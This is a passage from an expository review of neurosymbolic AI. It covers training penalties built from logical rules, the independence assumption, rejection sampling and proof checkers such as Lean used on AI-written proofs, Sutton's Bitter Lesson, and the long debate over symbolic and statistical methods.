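An older family of penalties, based on fuzzy logic, needs no compilation. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, and replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic. In one common version, Łukasiewicz logic, "A or B" has the value A + B, capped at 1, and "A and B" has the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The penalty is the amount by which a rule's value falls short of 1. Computing it takes time proportional to the length of the formula, which makes it attractive for rules too complicated to compile.

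The drawback is that two equivalent ways of writing a rule can produce different penalties. For example, the network might give Probability the value 0.82 and Logic the value 0.30. For the rule "Probability or Logic", the sum is 1.12, capped at 1, so the penalty is 0 and the network learns nothing from the rule. The rule "Probability, or Logic without Probability" is true in exactly the same states. But "Logic without Probability" has the value 0.30 + 0.18 − 1, which is below 0 and so becomes 0, leaving the whole rule with the value 0.82 and a penalty of 0.18.

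The semantic loss is the same for both sentences, −ln 0.874 or about 0.13, because it depends only on which states satisfy the rule. Xu and colleagues require this property. Their axioms include that a stricter rule never has a lower loss and that a rule fixing a single variable acts like an ordinary label. They prove that the semantic loss is the only function that satisfies all the axioms, up to a constant factor.

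They also ran into the wording problem when they tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. The first always had the value 1, and the second stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave a usable training signal.

### Learning from unlabelled images

The rule "exactly one class" can teach a network something even though it holds for every image. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each as a separate yes-or-no output. The chance that exactly one is true is 0.47. Given that the rule holds, the three probabilities become 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15, so training with the semantic loss raises the first probability and lowers the other two. Over many unlabelled images, this pushes the network to give one class a high probability for each image, which moves the boundaries between classes away from regions where images are common.

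Xu and colleagues tested this on three standard image collections with most of the labels hidden. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FASHION pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10 small colour photographs. The table shows test accuracy. Ladder networks were the leading rival method at the time.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Same network, labels only | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
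| MNIST | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| FASHION | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

On MNIST, a simpler penalty that rewards confident predictions and uses no logic reached 96.3%, so most of the gain there came from making the network's predictions more confident. When all the training data was labeled, the semantic loss made almost no difference on any of the three datasets, because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule.

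These results date from 2017 and 2018, and the CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run. Xu and colleagues noted that another method had already beaten that figure by about five percentage points. The experiments are still good evidence that a rule can replace some labels, though every image classifier could use this particular rule.

### No guarantee after training

Xu and colleagues also tested more difficult rules, on the grid paths and sushi rankings that Ahmed and colleagues later used to test their layer. The semantic loss raised the share of valid predictions from 7% to 70% for paths and from 3% to 55% for rankings. With it, 28.5% of the paths were completely correct. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%, because training had to balance the penalty against the ordinary loss.

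Part of the remaining gap comes from the particular penalty used, not from using penalties in general. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* adds a term that favours concentrating probability on one valid answer over spreading it among several. This raised the share of valid paths to 91.6%, the best result among the penalties that Ahmed and colleagues compared with their layer.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't matter when a rule has real exceptions, since a guarantee would then be a mistake. When a rule has no exceptions, a program can check each answer and reject the invalid ones, and a network trained with the penalty passes the check far more often than one trained without it. The deployed system must then keep the rules, at least in a checker, which weakens the second attraction. But checking an answer usually takes much less computation than summing over all possible answers.

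### What independent outputs cannot express

The semantic loss treats the network's outputs as independent given the input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the drawback with a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. The probability that the rule holds is 1 − *P*(red) × *P*(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 0.

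Suppose the network sees an unclear picture and gives red a probability of 0.6 and green 0.4. The loss lowers green's score by 0.19 and red's by 0.13. Because the less likely lamp's score falls faster, training ends with green's probability at zero, although the picture gave no evidence that green was off. A model that treats the lamps as independent and fully satisfies the rule cannot represent uncertainty about which of the two is on.

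They prove that, for rules in general, an independent model brings the loss to zero only if it fixes some variables with certainty and those values alone guarantee the rules. In the enrolment example, fixing Probability and AI at "yes" is enough, and Logic and KR can then take any values. These solutions are often separated from each other. If two handwritten digits must add up to 1, the only solutions are certainty in 0 then 1 or in 1 then 0, and no path of equally good solutions connects them. Training can therefore get stuck at the wrong one. A model that can represent any distribution over the states has no such gaps, because its loss is convex.

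Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that this analysis leaves out half of the loss. The full loss also uses negative examples, inputs labelled as breaking the rule. They built traffic lights from pairs of handwritten digits, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and labelled each pair only with whether the rule held. With negative examples, two independent networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. Without them, the networks predicted that both lamps were always off, even when both were on. A more flexible model, with a single output layer over all four combinations, did worse than the independent one, giving most of its probability to the same allowed combination whichever allowed picture it was given.

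They also point out that users normally combine the penalty with a loss on labelled data. This second reply is more relevant to rules about the world, because real data contains no negative examples for them. If red and green are never on together, no real picture shows both on. Negative examples do exist when the rule defines the label, as in the addition task from DeepProbLog.

In July 2025, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic-light test was too easy. Its negative examples are always two 1s, so they teach the network what a 1 looks like. Van Krieken and colleagues replaced the rule with a label for whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. Swapping every 0 and 1 gives the same labels, so the data cannot determine which reading is right. All 20 independent networks learned to predict the label,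 and 11 of them learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

Ideally, for a pair with different digits, the model would give 50% to "0 and 1" and 50% to "1 and 0". An independent model would need to give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, which puts 25% on each of the four combinations and gives the correct label a probability of only 50%.

The same paper acknowledges that a more flexible model is not enough. The table compares independent outputs with two flexible designs, one that has an output for each combination of digits and one that predicts the second digit after the first. The "even" loss trains the model to give equal probability to all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

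| Model | Loss | Traffic lights: digits read correctly | Traffic lights: calibration error | Different digits: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| One output per combination | Semantic | 69.3% | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| One output per combination | Even | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other | Semantic | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other | Even | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

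With the semantic loss, the third design is as overconfident about the different digits as the independent model. The even loss removes most of that overconfidence but makes the third design worse on traffic lights. Both sides are partly right. Assuming independence does no harm when the training data determine the answer. When they don't, the assumption prevents the model from representing its uncertainty accurately, but dropping it helps only with a suitable loss.

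*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep the convenience of assuming independence without its limits. The network starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them in steps. At each step it treats the hidden symbols as independent, given those already revealed. In the example of two digits that must differ, it could reveal the first as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose the other value for the second, which gives the 50–50 split between 01 and 10.

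On a digit-addition task designed so that the data leave some digits ambiguous, the method had a calibration error of 4.6 and read 71% of the digits correctly, compared with about 70 and 43% for the semantic loss. It also scaled to 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, where it found a shortest path 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for I-MLE. The method needs either rules that compile into a small circuit or an answer whose parts a program can check separately.

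### Training with an unfinished circuit

With a training penalty, the finished network does not need the circuit, but training still does, and for some rules compiling the circuit takes too long. Earlier methods stopped compiling early and used a circuit that covers only some of the allowed states. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen show in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* that this can push a network in the wrong direction.

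Their example has the same form as two of the enrolment rules: AI requires Probability, and every student takes Probability or Logic. If the probabilities are 0.99 for AI, 0.5 for Logic and 0.65 for Probability, the rules hold with probability 0.65175. Suppose the compiler stops before it considers students who take neither AI nor Logic. The states it has found that satisfy the rules add up to 0.6485, which is a lower bound. The violations it has found, students who take AI without Probability, add up to 0.3465, and subtracting this from 1 gives an upper bound of 0.6535.

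Both bounds are within 0.004 of the truth, but their gradients are not close.

| Circuit | Probability that the rules hold | Effect of raising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.65175 | −0.175 |
| Lower bound | 0.6485 | +0.15 |
| Upper bound | 0.6535 | −0.35 |
| Average of the two bounds | 0.651 | −0.10 |

Training on the lower bound alone would raise AI, which makes violations more likely. The average has the right sign. Dierckx and colleagues prove a limit on its error that a program can compute from the two partial circuits. Building the second circuit added almost nothing to the running time.

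The method was tested on learning the parameters of three Bayesian networks, with up to 150 seconds to compile the circuit for each question. The table gives the average error of the predicted probabilities on test questions. "Complete circuits only" leaves out any question whose circuit the compiler could not finish in ten minutes.

| Network | Before training | Lower bound | Upper bound | Both bounds | Complete circuits only |
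|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munin | 0.127 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Pigs | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| Water | 0.111 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0047 | 0.0473 |

Partial circuits beat complete ones on all three networks, mainly because they let the program learn from questions it would otherwise drop. Using both bounds worked best on two networks, but on the third, Munin, the lower bound alone did much better, perhaps because training with two circuits used the full hour allowed.

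None of these experiments trained a neural network. In an AIhub article of the same title (January 2026), the three researchers list testing inside complete neurosymbolic systems as future work. They add that the bounds can be loose for complicated rules and that the averaged gradient can still occasionally point in the wrong direction.

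## The case for learning from data and checking the answers

Exact layers and training penalties both require someone to write the rules down before training starts. Many researchers would rather put that effort into more data, more computation and general learning methods, and use rules only to check the results. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning.

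### Sutton's argument

Sutton's evidence is the history of AI. In 1997, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks.

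Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. Computing power barely changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge is the easiest way to get better results. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and general methods can use the increase, while systems built on human knowledge tend to stop improving. Sutton concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but he argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time and that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

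The semantic loss fits this account, since it helped a lot when few images had labels but hardly at all when all of them did.

The historical examples are weaker evidence against hard rules, because the knowledge that general methods beat was mostly advice about playing well. The chess programs kept the rules of chess, since a search has to know which moves are legal. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human games, but it was also given the rules. Its successor MuZero had to learn what its moves would lead to, but it received the list of legal moves in the current position. The rule that AI students must take Probability is more like the rule for how a bishop moves than advice on when to trade one. Sutton's recommendation goes further than his examples, though, because he would not build in even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

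Sutton has since qualified the lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Richard Sutton*), he said that general methods "have just totally won", but that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70. He regards language models as a mixed case because they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge through their training text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argued that the world is far more complex than any program, so a program has to keep updating its approximations. A compiled circuit, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes the rules.

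Others accept the lesson with reservations. O'Reilly's *Human-Pilled* (2026) describes the AI industry as a whole as having come to accept it. DeLong's *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) agrees that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for that to continue.

### Rules that models learn from examples

Sutton argues for leaving knowledge out because the "complexity is endless". The imaginary department needs only three rules, but a real one has exemptions, timetable clashes and a new set of requirements every few years. The 96 rules for Richardson and Domingos's department contradicted each other.

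A language model learns many such regularities without anyone writing them down. Kyle Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give an example from a very small model, with 135 million parameters, in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They convert the model's raw word probabilities into the chance that a word is a plausible continuation. For "airplane", that chance is 58% after "A computer is not an" and 0.1% after "A computer is an".

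But standard training only rewards a model for predicting the next word. A model can learn this way that "alcohol" fits after "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but it isn't directly taught that the word stops fitting when "not" is removed. Kyle Richardson and colleagues write relations like this as logical sentences and compute their weighted model count, using the model's probabilities as weights. Some sentences are easy to satisfy by luck, so they also compute the count with every variable at 50% and measure how far the model gets from that baseline towards 100%. For the enrolment rules, the baseline is 9 states out of 16, or 56%, so the independent model's 77% is only 48% of the way from there to full compliance.

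Pre-trained language models did poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones. The tests measured next-word probabilities in models that had no further training, so they don't show how often a finished assistant contradicts itself. But the results are evidence against the hope that scale alone will teach a model every rule.

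### Rejecting invalid samples

People who rely on learning can still apply the rules afterwards, by rejection sampling. A short calculation shows why the samples it accepts follow exactly the conditioned distribution. Let *q*(*s*) be the model's probability for a valid state *s*, and let *Z* be the share of samples that are valid. The program returns *s* on the first try with probability *q*(*s*). It returns *s* on the second try if the first sample was invalid and the second is *s*, which has probability (1 − *Z*) × *q*(*s*). Each further try adds another factor of 1 − *Z*, so the total is

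*q*(*s*) × [1 + (1 − *Z*) + (1 − *Z*)² + …] = *q*(*s*) ÷ *Z*.

In the independent enrolment model, the most common combination, Probability and AI, has a 25.4% probability on the first try. The second try adds 5.8%, the third 1.3% and all later tries 0.4%. The sum is 32.8%, the same probability as after deleting the impossible states and rescaling.

A similar argument gives the average number of tries, *T*. The program always makes one try, and with probability 1 − *Z* it has to start over. So *T* = 1 + (1 − *Z*) × *T*, which gives *T* = 1 ÷ *Z*.

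The table shows this applied to several problems. In the ranking models, each item-position pair is an independent variable that is true with probability 1/4 for four items or 1/10 for ten. The route model includes each of the 24 street segments with probability 1/2.

| Problem | Average tries | Tries for a 99% chance of a valid sample |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1.3 | 4 |
| Rankings of 4 items | 337 | 1,549 |
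| Routes on the small grid | 91,181 | about 420,000 |
| One valid sample in a million | 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |
| Rankings of 10 items | about 36 million | about 167 million |

These models have learned nothing about rankings or routes. Learning raises the share of valid samples, so filtering takes fewer tries. If a model breaks the rules in 1% of its samples, filtering removes every violation and takes 1.01 tries on average per valid sample. A training penalty for breaking the rules also raises the share of valid samples.

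Filtering also works for rules that are too large to compile, such as the rule that two Dota teams share no character. Geh and Mauá left that rule out of their test, but a program can check it by comparing ten names.

The result is exact only if the samples are complete and independent. Token masking, which blocks rule-breaking pieces of text one at a time, generally gives a different distribution. Telling the model why its last answer failed generally does too, although it often produces a valid answer much sooner.

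The checker must also be exact, especially when valid samples are rare. Suppose one sample in a million is valid and the checker accepts one in every thousand invalid samples. It then accepts about a thousand invalid samples for every valid one.

### Solvers and proof checkers as filters

A satisfiability solver can check general claims as well as single states. Suppose a language model outputs the claim that everyone who takes KR without Logic also takes Probability. The solver searches for a state that obeys the enrolment rules and contradicts the claim. It finds none, because a student without Logic must take Probability, so the claim follows from the rules. If the model outputs the claim that every KR student takes AI, the solver finds a counterexample, a student who takes only Logic and KR.

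A proof assistant does this for mathematics. In Lean, the most widely used one for AI-written proofs, a person or program writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. The proof can come from an unreliable generator, because the checker rejects any false step.

The largest test so far is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. Two months into the review of an earlier version, a reviewer found a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running an internal Claude model wrote the first complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

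The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others, with occasional instructions from one researcher. Anthropic then repeated the exercise without the platform or the researcher's instructions. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They had general tools such as a shared database and a code repository, where a grader checked what they submitted. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

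Checking each part separately makes proofs of this size possible. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of a correct proof on the first try, the chance that all of them were correct would be about 1.5 in ten trillion, so generating complete proofs and rejecting the faulty ones would be impractical. A program that checks each theorem and redoes only the failures would need about 29,530 attempts in all. This works because any valid proof of a theorem will do. When sampling from a distribution over enrolments, repairing the courses one at a time would change the distribution.

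The November run supports Sutton's argument, since a better model with general tools replaced a platform designed for the task. But the run still used a lot of human knowledge. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier formalisation. They also had Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that a community of mathematicians built over many years. Lean's rules are also as exact and hand-written as any in this field, so researchers disagree about whether such a system is a success for learning or a neurosymbolic system.

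Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. He told Patel that a program looking for a proof has a real goal, but that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

The proofs also weaken the argument that formal rules take too much work to write. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician holds a five-year grant for the work that the agents did in 11 days. If models can translate knowledge into logic this quickly, it becomes easier both to check answers against rules and to build the rules into probabilistic models.

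### Right once and right every time

Without a checker, users depend on the model being right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, which require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

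The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues computed how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

The middle column of the table gives the chance that at least one of four tries is correct. This is also how often a user would get a correct answer with four tries and a perfect checker.

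| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

Retrying helps the weakest model a lot but barely helps the strongest, because the strongest model's remaining mistakes are nearly the same every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Rejection sampling can't fix those mistakes in a reasonable number of attempts.

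Using a second model as the checker may not help either, since different models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models made 78 mistakes in 108 attempts at that variant, and 11 mistakes in total on the other three.

The test is deliberately hard on the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their development panel had got wrong. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, so on a single try the best models did at least as well as one person. Nobody measured how consistent the people were.

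About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and on families without images the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more computation to reason for longer, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Models have thus learned a good deal of elementary rule-following, as Sutton's supporters would expect. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed a detail that the question had changed. In those cases, it relied on what it had learned from examples instead of following the rule in the question.

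### What a checker cannot supply

A checker only accepts or rejects samples, so it gives no probabilities, and the accepted samples keep the original model's errors. Even with a good model, estimating probabilities by sampling is slow. Estimating a probability of 0.6% with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 17,000 accepted samples, while a PSDD computes the probability exactly in one pass.

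A filter also returns nothing if it finds no valid sample, and it can't show whether one exists. If a million tries produce none, the valid share is probably below three in a million, but it could be zero. Suppose a student asks for a plan that includes KR but neither AI nor Logic. A filter would keep drawing until it reached its limit, while a solver can immediately prove that no such plan exists. Proof search has the same weakness as a filter, because failing to find a proof does not show that a statement is false.

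A checker can verify only what someone has formalised. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what it should. Lean also lets authors leave gaps in a proof, marked with the word "sorry". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has no such gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib.

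Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable case for checking because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about more complicated objects also depends on those objects being defined correctly. Likewise, the enrolment checker would accept a plan with two courses at the same hour unless someone had written a rule about the timetable. For the question about the mugs, a checker can confirm that the answer is a whole number, but not that it is correct.

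## Do symbolic and statistical methods conflict?

Symbolic methods store knowledge as explicit statements and use rules to derive conclusions from them. Statistical methods, including neural networks, fit numerical parameters to data. Supporters of the two approaches have argued since the 1950s, recently over whether AI-written Lean proofs are a success for learning or for logic.

The debate over whether symbolic and statistical methods conflict mixes three questions. Logic and probability don't contradict each other mathematically. Engineers do run into conflicts when they combine the two in one program, but they have ways around most of them. Which of the two deserves researchers' time is partly an open question and partly a disagreement about terms.

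### Logic limits a probability, and data settle it

Logic and probability can be combined, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes that this can look strange at first, because logic deals with certain truths and probability with uncertainty. *Probabilistic Logic* (1986), by the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson, shows how to combine them. Logic determines which combinations of true and false sentences can occur. Nilsson calls these combinations sets of possible worlds. Probability then divides a total of 1 among them, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true.

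The sentences "takes AI", "if AI, then Probability" and "takes Probability" can be true or false of a student in eight combinations, but four of these are contradictory. For instance, a student can't take AI, satisfy the rule and skip Probability. Suppose the department knows only that 67% of students take AI and that the rule holds for everyone.

| Takes AI | "If AI, then Probability" | Takes Probability | Share of students |
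|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 67% |
| True | False | False | 0 |
| False | True | True | Between 0 and 33% |
| False | True | False | The rest of the 33% |

The share of students who take Probability could be anything from 67% to 100%. It is 82% in the records, but the rule and the share taking AI are not enough to determine that figure.

Nilsson's general result is

*p*(rule) + *p*(AI) − 1 ≤ *p*(Probability) ≤ *p*(rule).

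If the rule had a probability of only 0.9, the interval would run from 57% to 90%. If every student takes AI, the interval narrows to a single value, which is 100% if the rule is also certain. This is the usual deduction that someone who takes AI must take Probability, so ordinary logic is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

More facts can only narrow an interval, but they often leave it wide. Even if the department knows all three enrolment rules and the shares for all four courses, the most common combination, Probability and AI only, could have any probability from 21% to 63%.

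- **Upper limit:** 34% of students take KR and only 30% take Logic, so at least 4% take KR without Logic. They must all take AI, which leaves at most 63% who take AI with Probability alone.
- **Lower limit:** at most 34% of students can combine AI with KR. At most 12% can combine it with Logic, because 18 of the 30 Logic students skip Probability. This leaves at least 21%.

The true figure is 54%, and only data about combinations of courses can supply it.

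Without such data, one has to add an assumption. Nilsson suggests choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, the most evenly spread one that fits the known facts. In the small example, it puts the share taking Probability at 83.5%, close to the true 82%, but it gives the most common combination about 36%, far from the true 54%. This distribution is the independent model refitted with the rules enforced, so it has that model's weakness.

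*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* discusses a case where the interval of possible probabilities is uninformative. Suppose we know that 90% of birds fly and want the probability that a yellow bird flies. In some distributions that fit the facts, every yellow bird flies, and in others none do, so the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Maximum entropy gives 90%, because it treats colour as irrelevant unless there is evidence otherwise.

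Many programming languages that combine logic with probability do not show users such an interval. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, gives the example of knowing only that Alice or Carol smokes. Most of these languages either reject the statement or add an assumption that picks one distribution.

Statistics can contradict a logical rule. Suppose students who take AI must also take Probability, but a survey finds that 67% take AI and only 60% take Probability. No distribution could match both figures and the rule. Nilsson suggests moving such numbers to nearby values that are consistent. The conflict is between pieces of information rather than methods, since purely statistical information can also be inconsistent, as when someone gives heads and tails a 60% chance each. *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic*, a reply to Nilsson from the 1980s, argues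 that his logic is already part of ordinary probability theory.

### What a probability attached to a rule means

Translating between logic and statistics easily goes wrong when rules have exceptions. The sentence "if KR, then AI" is true of 79 of the 100 students, because the 66 who don't take KR satisfy it automatically. But only 13 of the 34 KR students, or 38%, take AI. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) compares these two readings of an "if … then" rule and cites an argument that the conditional reading, here 38%, is more reasonable in practice.

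Bacchus describes another gap in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, a paper from the 1980s. Statistical claims are hard to state in Nilsson's method because it gives probabilities to sentences. Being 99% sure that every AI student takes Probability is different from knowing that 99% of AI students do. One transfer student who skipped Probability would make it false that every AI student takes the course, but would barely change the percentage who do.

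These differences disappear for a hard rule. If the rule "if AI, then Probability" has probability 1, every AI student takes Probability with probability 1, and the share of AI students who take it is 100%. Logic and probability are therefore easiest to combine when impossible cases get exactly zero probability, whereas the weights in Markov logic need careful interpretation.

### Brittle rules, noisy data and gradients

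Engineers who object to logic usually point to noise. Belle lists the standard complaints: thermometers give wrong readings, smoking raises the risk of cancer without always causing it, and some causes are missing from the model. If even one false record violates a hard rule, the model assigns the whole dataset probability zero.

No one can write down all the rules, either. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to encode general knowledge by hand, and argues that experts can build symbolic parts for a narrow field, such as theorem proving, but not for everything a general language model covers. These are good reasons not to write the whole model in logic, but a model can still use a few rules that are known to be exact, such as a rule that every item in a ranking has one position.

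The other common objection is that logical rules give training no gradient, because a rule is either satisfied or broken and a slight change to a network usually doesn't affect which. The semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer avoid this problem by training networks through the probability that a rule holds, which does change smoothly.

Steps that pick a single option are harder to train with gradients. A shortest-path search returns one path, and a small change in its inputs usually returns the same one. The same problem arises when language models call programs. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), most such systems instead combine pre-trained models with prompting, examples in the prompt, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model based on the result of running its code. Rewards give a coarser signal than gradients, but the rise of coding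 agents shows that learning from them can work.

### Darwiche's argument for fusion

Darwiche accepts that purely symbolic models are too brittle for some parts of the real world. But he argues that people still associate logic only with the use that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1959, which was to represent knowledge about the world and reason from it. Because logic works poorly for that purpose in some important applications, he says, researchers give it a lower priority than it deserves. Logic is now also used to learn from data and rules together, as in PSDDs, and to analyse trained models.

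In one example of such analysis, a neural network looks at a 16 × 16 image of black and white pixels and decides whether it shows a 1 or a 2. The network computes with real numbers, but as a whole it maps 256 yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. A logical circuit can represent that function exactly. Darwiche reports the results for two networks with the same design that started training from different random numbers:

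| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Connections in the compiled circuit | 3,653 | 440 |
| Pixels one must flip to change the decision, on average | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Most pixels needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies differ by little more than one percentage point, but the first network is three times as robust. The robustness averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, which no test set could. But almost all of those images look like random noise, so the average is weak evidence of robustness on real digits. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Still, the example supports Darwiche's point that logic can be useful even for tasks whose rules nobody could write down, such as recognizing a handwritten 2.

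Darwiche wants logic, probability and machine learning fused, and concludes that AI education should stop treating them as "either in competition or merely in modular harmony". He doesn't define fusion technically, but a PSDD is a good example. The rules determine its branches and the data determine the numbers on them, so neither part works without the other. A language model that sends its answers to a proof checker is modular, because one could replace either part and keep the other.

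Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, makes a similar complaint about tools that combine language models with solvers. He argues that these tools lack the strong guarantees of traditional symbolic algorithms and that their two parts are not synchronised closely enough. He proposes a system in which every step updates a symbolic state and a neural "intuition" about it in parallel.

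Recent experience also gives reasons to prefer separate modules. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean used a checker that was not designed for neural networks. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that large pre-trained models can now do the perception that earlier neurosymbolic systems had to learn. DeepProbLog trained its digit reader through the rules of addition, but a current model can already read digits. The paper argues that the remaining task is to decide which symbols and program a problem needs.

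If any valid answer will do, as with a proof, a separate checker is enough and is easier to build. Darwiche's case for fusion is strongest when the task needs exact probabilities over the possible states, because the rules then have to be part of the calculation.

### From symbols against neurons to hybrids

*Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, traces the dispute over research priorities back to the early days of AI. Marcus is a participant in the dispute and has argued for most of his career for combining the two approaches. In his account, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky assumed that AI had to manipulate symbols, as algebra does, while Frank Rosenblatt thought that networks of simple units that add up numbers were a better basis. The two approaches were never strictly incompatible, since Warren McCulloch and Walter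 Pitts had recognised in 1943 that such networks could carry out logic.

In the 1980s, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland revived neural networks as an alternative to symbols, an approach known as connectionism. They wrote in 1986 that symbols are not "of the essence of human computation". A long debate followed about the English past tense and whether children who say "walked" apply a rule or generalise from similar verbs. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and separately Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, argued that such networks had trouble generalising to new combinations. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *Two rival AI approaches combine to let machines learn about the world* still described two camps that had historically not got along.

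By the time LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed the field in *Nature*, neural networks were winning most contests, and these three were among the researchers most responsible. They noted that networks had quickly become competitive at translation without any explicit grammar, and doubted that understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions. They expected major progress from combining learning with complex reasoning, but said this would take new methods to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors".

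Six years later, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) wrote in *Deep Learning for AI* that scaling alone could not overcome some deficiencies of deep learning. They listed abilities that symbolic AI had tried to achieve, such as reasoning in steps, recombining pieces of knowledge and handling abstract variables, and said they wanted neural networks to learn all of them while still computing with real-valued vectors. They share the symbolists' goals but disagree about the means.

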